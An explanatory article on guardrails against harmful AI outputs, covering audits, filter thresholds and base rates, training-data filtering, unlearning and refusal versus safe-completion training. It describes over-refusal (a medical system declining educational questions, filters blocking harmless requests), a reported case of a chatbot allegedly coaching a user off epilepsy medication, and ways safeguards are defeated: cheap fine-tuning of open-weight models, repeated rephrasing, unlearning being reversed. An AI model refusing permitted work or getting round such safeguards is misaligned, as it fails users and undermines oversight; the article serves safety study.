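# Guardrails That Prevent Harmful AI Outputs: How They Work and How They Depend on the Field of Use

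## What guardrails are and when blocking an output is worth it

A guardrail is a mechanism that stops or changes an AI system's undesirable output before it reaches a person or takes effect. The output can be a chatbot's answer, an image, a piece of code, or a command that a program sends to another machine. Developers use guardrails to prevent harms such as help with weapons, invented legal citations and dangerous medical advice. Every guardrail lets some harmful outputs through and blocks some harmless ones, and how serious each kind of mistake is varies a great deal between fields of use.

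Burt, Maietta and Posniewski use the word "guardrails" more narrowly in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, to mean only the filters that a company places around a finished model, such as keyword lists and detectors of abusive language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a wider set of measures that it calls "mitigations", from the choice of training data to limits on who may use a model. The wider sense is more useful for comparing fields, because a developer can often stop the same harmful answer at several points.

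### What an audit does and what a guardrail does

An audit is a structured examination of a system, its records or its developer. It reports problems but does not itself block outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which outside experts get access to a company's non-public information and verify its safety and security claims. Audits can also be narrower. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes ethical, legal and technical audits, and notes that a technical audit can take place before or after a system's release.

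Suppose the parent of a child with type 1 diabetes asks a chatbot what to do about a high blood-sugar reading. The right dose of insulin depends on how much of the last dose is still working in the body ("insulin on board"). A full second dose on top of an active one can push the child's blood sugar dangerously low. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* scored chatbots' answers to such questions on dosing and on whether they warned adequately about stacking doses. With bare prompts, the share of answers with a potential safety failure ranged from 34.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. When the prompt mentioned a recent dose or meal, these failures became very rare in all four models.

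An audit like this can locate a weakness, measure it, and suggest a repair, such as having the chatbot ask about the last dose before it gives any advice. A guardrail works on individual answers. A program checks the draft for a recommended dose, then looks for the time of the last injection in the conversation. If the time is missing, the program replaces the dose with a question before the parent sees the answer.

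An audit cannot stop a draft answer from reaching the parent, and the chatbot goes on answering until the developer ships a repair. A good test result also doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be safe. *User Beware*, a case series on dosing for patients with kidney impairment, points out that language models sample their answers from a probability distribution, so identical prompts can produce meaningfully different doses. One safe answer shows only that the system can give a safe dose. Asking a thousand times gives a decent estimate of how often it does, but only for that version of the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that as systems change, an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". They recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. Continuous monitoring shortens the time between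 an error and its discovery, but it becomes a guardrail only when someone connects the alarm to a mechanism that holds the answer back.

The gap matters most where nobody can undo the harm. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported that a family is suing OpenAI over a user's death, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, coached her to stop taking her prescribed epilepsy medication. If the allegation is right, an audit a month later might have protected other patients, but it would have come too late for her.

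*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) counts examining guardrails as part of auditing deployed AI systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal audits that check whether a company's usage monitoring, access controls and incident response work in practice. According to that paper, such audits can assess whether the company would detect a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model give what its safeguards should withhold), but not how often jailbreaks succeed, which requires testing the model.

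### One request, from training data to insulin pump

The same parent might instead use a diabetes clinic's chatbot that has more power because it runs as an agent, an AI system that acts through tools. It can message the pharmacy and change the settings on the child's insulin pump. The parent types that the child's blood sugar reading is high and asks for a correction.

The earliest guardrail came long before that message, when the developer assembled the training data and could leave out documents that teach dangerous skills. For insulin this would be self-defeating, because the same knowledge underlies both fatal and safe doses. Knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual-use. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen research, which helps a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Later training shapes the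 model's behaviour instead of its knowledge. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and refusals, or rewards the answers that people or other models prefer. At this stage the model might learn to ask about the last injection before answering.

The next guardrail is limiting access. The developer decides which customers may use the model, the clinic decides which patients may log in, and either can turn off abilities a user does not need.

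A classifier can score the parent's message before the main model starts work. A classifier is a model that scores a text, image or action for belonging to a category, such as "harmful". The clinic can also add a guard model, a language model that judges prompts and answers, and give it a clinic-specific rule, such as that no child's dose may change without a nurse. While the main model computes its answer, a probe can check the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, for patterns that tend to accompany harmful output. Once there is a draft, classifiers and guard models can check it too, and a stricter program can require any dose in it to match the child's care plan.

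Suppose the draft passes and the agent issues a tool call, which is a request to the pump with the new setting. A permission check can block the request if the setting exceeds a fixed maximum, and the system can hold a risky change until a nurse approves it. Once the request reaches the pump, the pump applies the setting and no guardrail remains to stop it.

Early guardrails cover every future user but work without knowledge of the individual case, while late ones can take into account the particular child and dose but have very little time. Late guardrails also don't have to block an output outright. *MDIA* (2026), a system of several cooperating AI models for medical tasks, checks each drug in a writing task against the patient's condition. In one test case, the system was asked to translate advice to take loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for a patient with a fever of 38.5 °C, although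 doctors advise against the drug in feverish diarrhoea. The check can refuse such a task or add a warning in the language of the leaflet (Kiswahili, in one example). When the developers extended the check from writing tasks to every task, the system's score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50. It had begun to decline educational questions merely because they mentioned a drug.

### False positives, misses and rare harms

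Over-refusal is declining or blocking a request that should have gone through. For a filter, the corresponding measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) treats misses as the risk that remains after filtering, and counts both false positives and delay as lost usability. The delay affects every user, including those whose answers pass.

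A filter usually bases its decision on a numerical score. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) evaluates a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment the developer specifies, and ordinary code then blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. The developer can also choose a middle range of scores and send only those cases to a second check.

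There are ready-made rules for choosing the threshold, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two. One maximises the sum of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received and blocks everything at or above it. This catches every harmful example already collected but does not guarantee catching new ones. Neither rule accounts for how common harmful cases are in real use, which matters a great deal.

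Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, or the share of exchanges that are harmful, is 1 in 10,000. A filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

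Under 9% of the roughly 1,095 flagged exchanges are harmful. The filter is good, but harmless exchanges are so much more common that wrongly flagging 0.1% of them produces far more alarms than catching 95% of the harmful ones. If 1 exchange in 100 were harmful, about 91% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. At the original base rate, the false positive rate would have to drop below 0.01% for even half the alarms to be correct. General-purpose filters can have much higher false positive rates. In a medical test in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), one blocked over 98% of harmful queries but had a false positive rate of 6.4%.

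### The blocking rule

Whether a filter with 91% false alarms is worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let B be the loss from blocking a harmless output, H the loss from passing a harmful one, and p the probability that a given output is harmful. Assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

Blocking is a mistake only if the output is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Passing is a mistake only if the output is harmful, so its expected cost is p × H. Blocking is cheaper when

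p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + H) > B, and therefore:

block when p > B / (B + H).

This result is standard in decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form for any classifier whose two errors have different costs. In a numerical example from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a false alarm costs 20, a miss costs 80, and the event has a probability of 0.30. Acting has an expected cost of 0.70 × 20 = 14, and holding back has an expected cost of 0.30 × 80 = 24. Acting is therefore the better choice, which agrees with the result because 0.30 is above the threshold of 20/(20 + 80) = 0.20.

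So it can be right to block an output that is probably harmless. Elkan makes a similar point about banks, which may sensibly refuse a large credit card purchase that is most likely legitimate. In his example, a wrong refusal costs the bank $20 in annoyance, a correct refusal is worth $20, an approved fraud costs the full amount, and a legitimate sale earns 2%. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 23%, and a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 4%, so a single service can need many thresholds.

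For AI outputs, consider three cost ratios. They are illustrations, not measurements.

If one harmful answer about weapons is as bad as 10,000 needless refusals, then H = 10,000B. The threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, so the filter should block on faint suspicion. In a writing tool, wrongly allowing a coarse joke might be as annoying as wrongly blocking one. Then H = B, and the filter should block only what is more likely harmful than not. In a conversation with someone in crisis, a harmful reply is worse than no reply, but silence also does harm. If H = 2B, the threshold is one third.

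The harm done by each kind of error also determines whether the filter from the worked example is worth running at all. The filter reduces the number of harmful exchanges that go through from 100 to 5, but it also blocks about 1,000 harmless ones.

| Illustration | Block when p exceeds | Total cost, no filter | Total cost, with filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weapons help (H = 10,000B) | 0.01% | 1,000,000B | about 51,000B |
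| Crisis conversation (H = 2B) | 33% | 200B | about 1,010B |
| Coarse joke (H = B) | 50% | 100B | about 1,005B |

For weapons help the filter removes about 95% of the cost. In the other two rows it makes matters worse, and the service would do better without it, or with a much higher threshold. The break-even point is where a harmful pass costs about 10.5 times as much as a wrong block. (A crisis line would of course have a higher base rate than 1 in 10,000, which would help the filter's case.)

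The first recipe in *Beyond Red-Teaming* gives one percentage point of misses the same weight as one percentage point of false positives. In this traffic, that means treating 1 missed harmful exchange as being as bad as 9,999 wrongly blocked harmless ones. That weighting is right for stakes like those in the weapons row but badly wrong for the joke.

The rule needs a correction in the crisis case, because it assumes that correct decisions do no harm. If a filter rightly stops a harmful reply but the person gets nothing in its place, the lack of a reply can still harm them. Suppose that harm is also B. In the general form of the rule, the threshold becomes B/(B + H − B), which for H = 2B is one half instead of one third. A service that replaces the blocked reply with a good one, such as a warm message and a way to reach a human, reduces the harm from both right and wrong blocks, so it can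 block more readily.

These thresholds apply to true probabilities, and a filter's score may not be one. Developers often train classifiers on data that is about half harmful, and a score of 0.9 then means a 90% chance of harm only if half of all exchanges in use are harmful. Elkan proves a formula for converting such a score to a new base rate if nothing else has changed. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, the 0.9 becomes about 0.09%, which is still high enough to block under the weapons threshold but far too low under the other two.

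Developers reason roughly this way when they write rules for a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing one response for all of them. The probability p is then the share of senders who would do harm with the answer. The document says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others. Under the blocking rule, that makes sense only if the harm is about a million times as bad as a needless refusal, which is plausible for a weapon capable of mass casualties. It says other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high, so H is smaller than B.

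### What changes from field to field

How the rule applies in a field depends on six things: how severe and reversible the harm is, how often outputs are harmful, how much is lost when an output is blocked, whether anyone can check that an output is correct, whether users adapt to get past the filter, and who controls the model.

H depends on how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. A lawyer who catches a false citation before filing loses an hour, but nobody can take back a released pathogen. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* also includes factors such as how many people a harm affects, who they are and how long it lasts.

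As the worked example showed, how likely an alarm is to be correct depends on the base rate of harmful content. That rate varies with a service's traffic, so a filter's accuracy measured on a general chatbot does not carry over to a children's game or a chemistry service.

B depends on the harm done by withholding an output, which people tend to underestimate. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) go further and argue that withholding can itself be a danger, for instance when a security tool excludes the unfamiliar approach that someone needs to recognise a vulnerability. They offer this as a possibility to investigate, not as something they observed. In medicine, a filter that blocks a risky question before the model reads it also prevents the careful,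 explained refusal that the model might have written. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found this loss in its tests.

How well p can be estimated depends on whether anyone can check that the output is correct. A program can look up a legal citation or run a piece of code. A dose is harder to check because the text alone doesn't show whether it is right. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a set of 5,001 scenarios covering 87 common medications, is based on the fact that the same drug can be safe for one patient and harmful for another, so a guardrail that reads only the content must either miss hazards or block safe actions. Supplying the patient's details is not enough by itself. Without special training, the models tested were hardly less accurate when the researchers removed the patient profile, which suggests that they had barely used it. Burt and colleagues make a related criticism of filters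 in general, that plausible but inaccurate medical or financial guidance contains no banned words and looks normal.

An error rate measured on ordinary questions is a fair guide to how a filter will handle the parent with the insulin question, who isn't trying to defeat it, but someone who wants weapons help will rephrase and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of slipping through, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies no filter can be perfect, and they also give a lower bound on the expected loss. If α is the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the least loss that such an output causes, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however small the filter's average error.

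Finally, a guardrail works only while someone keeps it on. A company that offers its model over the internet runs the filters on its own computers and can update them quickly. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whoever holds a copy controls the filters. A hospital can add stricter checks than the developer used, but someone with bad intentions can run the model without any.

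## Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model learns facts from the text it trains on, so if the developer removes documents that teach a dangerous subject, the model can reveal little about it, however someone phrases the question. This is useful for open-weight models because anyone who holds a copy can switch off the filters around it, but adding knowledge the model never learned is harder.

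Data filtering matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies after release. These models can be trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy can usually remove that training within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen text. To get around a data filter, they have to teach the model the missing subject, so the filter's value depends on how much work that takes.

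### A filter for biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in biological weapons.

The main training set held about 410 million web documents, too many to check each one carefully, so the researchers first screened them with a list of keywords. They used a language model to extract specialised terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology and kept 6,178 of the terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went into the training set without further checks. In tests on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but on the more varied of two test sets, more than half of the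 documents it flagged were harmless. The list included terms such as "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", which also appear in harmless documents.

The second screen was a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It was run only on documents that the keyword screen had flagged. This arrangement is called a cascade: a check that needs little computing power is run on everything, and a more demanding one is run on whatever the first check flags. The classifier discarded any document in which a passage scored above 0.0105, on a scale where 1 means certainly sensitive. A threshold this low would produce too many false positives in a chatbot, but here each false positive removes only one document out of hundreds of millions. Building and running the whole cascade took less than 1% of the computing power used for training the model.

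The last step was to train on the remaining documents. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The final phase, covering the last 50 billion tokens, used a mixture with more science and instructions. The paper's "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes all documents flagged by the keywords, which were 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase.

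| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated one by one | General ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The first two columns give scores on the biology questions, where guessing yields 25%. A model can easily beat guessing on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the original WMDP-Bio, a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. In the second column, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options. Filtering lowered these scores to the level of guessing, but it lowered multiple-choice scores less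 than half of the way to that level. General ability, an average over four standard tests, fell by half a point when filtering used keywords alone. It rose slightly in the versions with the classifier, which returns harmless science to the training set.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers from the sensitive field. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breakers, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics.

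Resisting ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because, as *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges, someone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at under $100 in rented computing, if suitable text is available. Most of the protection therefore comes from the difficulty of obtaining that text. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless proxy.

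Removing data from training gives little protection if the data is public, because someone can later fine-tune the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters. These models train on amino acid sequences instead of sentences and help biologists predict, for example, the effects of mutations. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and stayed about as good on all others. But most of the loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance and took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model.

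One finding in favour of filtering is that a model trained without data on a viral family did not readily generalise to it from other families, so the data itself was the limiting factor. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data, or to the models, as well as filtering.

### Unlearning and suppression

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result after training. The developer alters a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material, which costs much less than retraining it from scratch. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject towards a random direction while keeping its other representations unchanged.

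Unlearning tends not to last. None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood deliberate fine-tuning, and for the older methods, training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore WMDP-Bio scores to their original level. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when trained on separate, harmless data. Since harmless text doesn't contain the missing facts, much of the knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning.

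A company that keeps control of its model can manage this problem by repeating the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that doing so lowered the biology scores again, even in models that had just been trained on the forbidden material. The company can't do this to copies that others download after an open release.

The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning is less settled than *Deep Ignorance* suggests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because models this small are too weak to show truly dangerous abilities. Restoring medical ability took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning after filtering out whole documents as it did after RMU. The figure rose to 13 times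 when they removed single tokens instead, a method that would cut only the medical words from an article on hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella in passing. Their subject, model sizes and measure of recovery all differ from those in *Deep Ignorance*, and any of these could explain the smaller advantage.

Removing tokens also caused a greater initial loss of ability in the unwanted subject than removing whole documents did. With tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth when whole documents were removed. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for a method that nobody has publicly tested on the largest models.

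Another way to strengthen a filter might be to teach the model falsehoods about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with errors, making one version with errors a non-expert would miss and another with obvious ones. They mixed these synthetic documents into the final phase of training. On multiple-choice questions the models became slightly slower to relearn the subject, but on the other tests the false documents did not help, and they often raised the biology scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the topic and so better at guessing, and that the errors never formed a coherent false belief because they were invented separately for each document.

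Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success using the removed documents themselves. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of these, making the model worse at predicting them. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering plus RMU. That is about twenty times as many as with filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens in such a model's original training.

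### Supplied text and bad behaviour

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a layperson could answer only with the right research abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breakers weakened this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A person who can find the passage can also read it, which reduces the added danger, though a model may still help them understand it. A company that hosts its own model can make use of this weakness by leaving the knowledge out of the model and connecting a restricted library for customers it trusts.

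Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because dangerous science consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, while toxicity needs no special facts. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, and it may be worse at recognising insults if its training data contained none. The paper leaves this hypothesis open.

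Filtering could also undermine refusal training if it made a model bad at recognising dangerous questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. After token removal, the model declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one did, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The model with whole documents removed declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This signal is crude, and filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different parts of the missing subject.

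### Which subjects can be cut out

Dual-use virology suits this guardrail because it has its own vocabulary and a literature that most people never need. But removing a topic always affects the model's knowledge of other topics too. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the model's error rose by 4.09 on their scale for medical questions, by 0.59 for questions in the neighbouring field of biology, and by 0.16 for general questions. If dual-use virology were removed, virologists working on vaccines would be affected much more than people in neighbouring fields.

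Removing dangerous material from training data is less suited to cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program in order to repair it is also much of an attacker's work, and a model learns that skill from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. The Frontier Model Forum argues that removing all the relevant material would severely degrade a model's usefulness for defence. It adds that a model may develop a dangerous ability by combining individually harmless documents, which no document filter would catch. The Forum gives no measurements for either point, but both follow from how general the skill is.

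*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering would have. But the cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, so the experiment tested the removal of academic knowledge, not the practical skill of breaking into a computer. The paper acknowledges that clean separation may be impossible by any method where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

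Their modules do help with unreliable labels. When half the training data had no label, the filtered model learned the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. The model with modules learned them only as well as an unfiltered model does after 60%, probably because unlabelled text on a subject mostly changed the module that already specialised in it. Missing labels are a realistic worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering errors among the obstacles, along with cost, the internet's many languages and the fact that whether a text is harmful depends on context. An English keyword list, for instance, will miss most harmful text in Russian.

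When hazardous knowledge is too useful to delete, a developer can try to restrict access to it instead. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to use such knowledge only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The developer's software can insert the marker, but a user's message cannot. This protection works only while the developer controls that software, so anyone running an open-weight copy could insert the marker. With the modular design of Roland and colleagues, by contrast, the developer can delete the dangerous module before release.

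### Images of children

Image generators pose a different problem, because they can combine things that appear only separately in their training data. Developers have long removed known child sexual abuse images from training sets. The makers of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures, did so by matching digital fingerprints of known material and searching for keywords. But a generator trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if its training set contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing all images of children from training sets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

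In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well pictures of children can be filtered out of training data. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. The best found about 94% of them, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Because most pictures contain no child, roughly two thirds of those it flagged were flagged by mistake. In a collection of 34 million images, the filter they chose discarded more than a quarter and still left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children. Running it took eight high-end processors nine days, and commercial training sets can be a hundred times as large.

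Creţu and colleagues tested what the filtered models could still produce by using a legal and harmless stand-in, images of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made such images harder to generate, but at most 12 attempts gave a high chance of success. Further training removed the remaining protection, and could do so even when the filter had missed nothing. They conclude that current filters offer limited protection to closed models and "no protection to open-weight models".

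The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* comes largely from what the filter removes. Expert papers on dangerous biology are scarce and hard to replace, while ordinary pictures of children are everywhere. Removing sexual content instead is also difficult because it is harder to define. Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator, could still produce such content even though its developers had excluded pictures with high scores for it. A hosted service can at least check each finished picture with an image classifier. An earlier team went further and removed every picture of a person from its training set, and it could not get the resulting model to draw people at all. This prevents abuse images but also rules out most of what people use image generators for.

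## Training a model to refuse or to give a safer answer

Much dangerous knowledge is too useful to cut out of the training data, so developers also train models in how to respond when someone asks for it. For years they trained models to refuse, but newer methods train them to give a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. Either way, training only changes how likely a model is to give each kind of answer, so it cannot guarantee that the model will never give a harmful one.

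### From human ratings to written rules

After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers usually train it to refuse in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which contain refusals. In reinforcement learning, it generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores are based on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores new answers.

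Human ratings are expensive and don't spell out the rules behind them. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced many of the human ratings for harmfulness with ratings from a model applying written principles. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains the model on the text of the rules. The developer adds the safety policy for a topic to a prompt, has a model reason about the policy and answer, and then deletes the policy. The model in training sees only the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to recall the relevant rules before it replies. OpenAI used this method for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

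That reasoning still ended in a choice between answering and refusing. *OR-Bench* (2024), which introduced a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, warns that refusal is "a false binary", because a model can also respond without refusing or giving the harmful answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two prompts about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both ask for the same electrical specifications. One reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other sounds slightly more like a plan to do damage, and o3 replied only that it couldn't help. The model had judged what the user seemed to want, so a change of tone changed its response even though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

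### Rewarding a safe answer

OpenAI introduced safe-completions, its alternative to refusal training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method bases training on whether the answer would do harm rather than whether the user seems to mean harm. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The old policy required the model to refuse any prompt that came too close to asking for instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one forbids answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a procedure. Intent still counts when the user states it. If someone says they plan to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information that it could give to others.

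The supervised stage works as in deliberative alignment, except that the model chooses among three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly. It gives general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts a subject but doesn't ban it. It declines, briefly explains why and offers alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe. A judge model with access to the policy discards any training example whose answer is unsafe.

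In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a serious or clear violation, and in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score, h, can be high for either of two reasons: the answer does what the user asked (direct help), or it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being through explanation and safer alternatives (indirect help). The reward is

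r = h × s.

To use made-up scores, complete instructions for something dangerous might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a lawful way to reach the same goal might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the informative refusal. GPT-5 gave this kind of refusal to the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full. It withheld the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

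Multiplying the scores also has drawbacks. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.8) earns more than a faultless answer that helps a little less (h = 0.7, s = 1). And because the reward never falls below zero, a catastrophic answer scores no worse than a safe but completely useless one, whereas under the blocking rule it could count as thousands of times worse. In a field like weapons, strictness has to come from the policy and the safety score, which must be close to zero for any answer that contains dangerous detail.

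### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. An automated grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. Each model answered every prompt four times, and other graders scored the answers for safety and, if safe, for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3 in all three groups. The difference was 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, 10 on malicious ones and less on benign ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful in every group.

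GPT-5 differs from o3 in far more than its safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more helpful by over a point on malicious ones, where the refusal model had offered no help. It was safer on dual-use prompts but only about as safe on benign and malicious ones, so much of GPT-5's 10-point safety gain on malicious prompts probably came from its other improvements.

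Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Even with the new training, reviewers considered about one answer in ten unsafe, but the unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

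### The same task with different intentions

If a test's benign and malicious prompts describe unrelated tasks, it cannot show whether a model responds to intent, because the malicious prompts may also be more technical or more specific. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by presenting each task in benign, dual-use and malicious versions with similar detail and difficulty. Each set also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. The benchmark has 115 sets, or 805 prompts, covering seven kinds of harm. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people reviewed the result.

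Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on sets of three versions of a task and counted a set as safe only if all three answers were safe. Models with the same average safety can score differently on this measure. A model that fails on one version of every task answers safely 67% of the time but never answers a whole set safely. A model that fails on all three versions of every third task has the same average, but two-thirds of its sets are safe. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered more whole sets safely.

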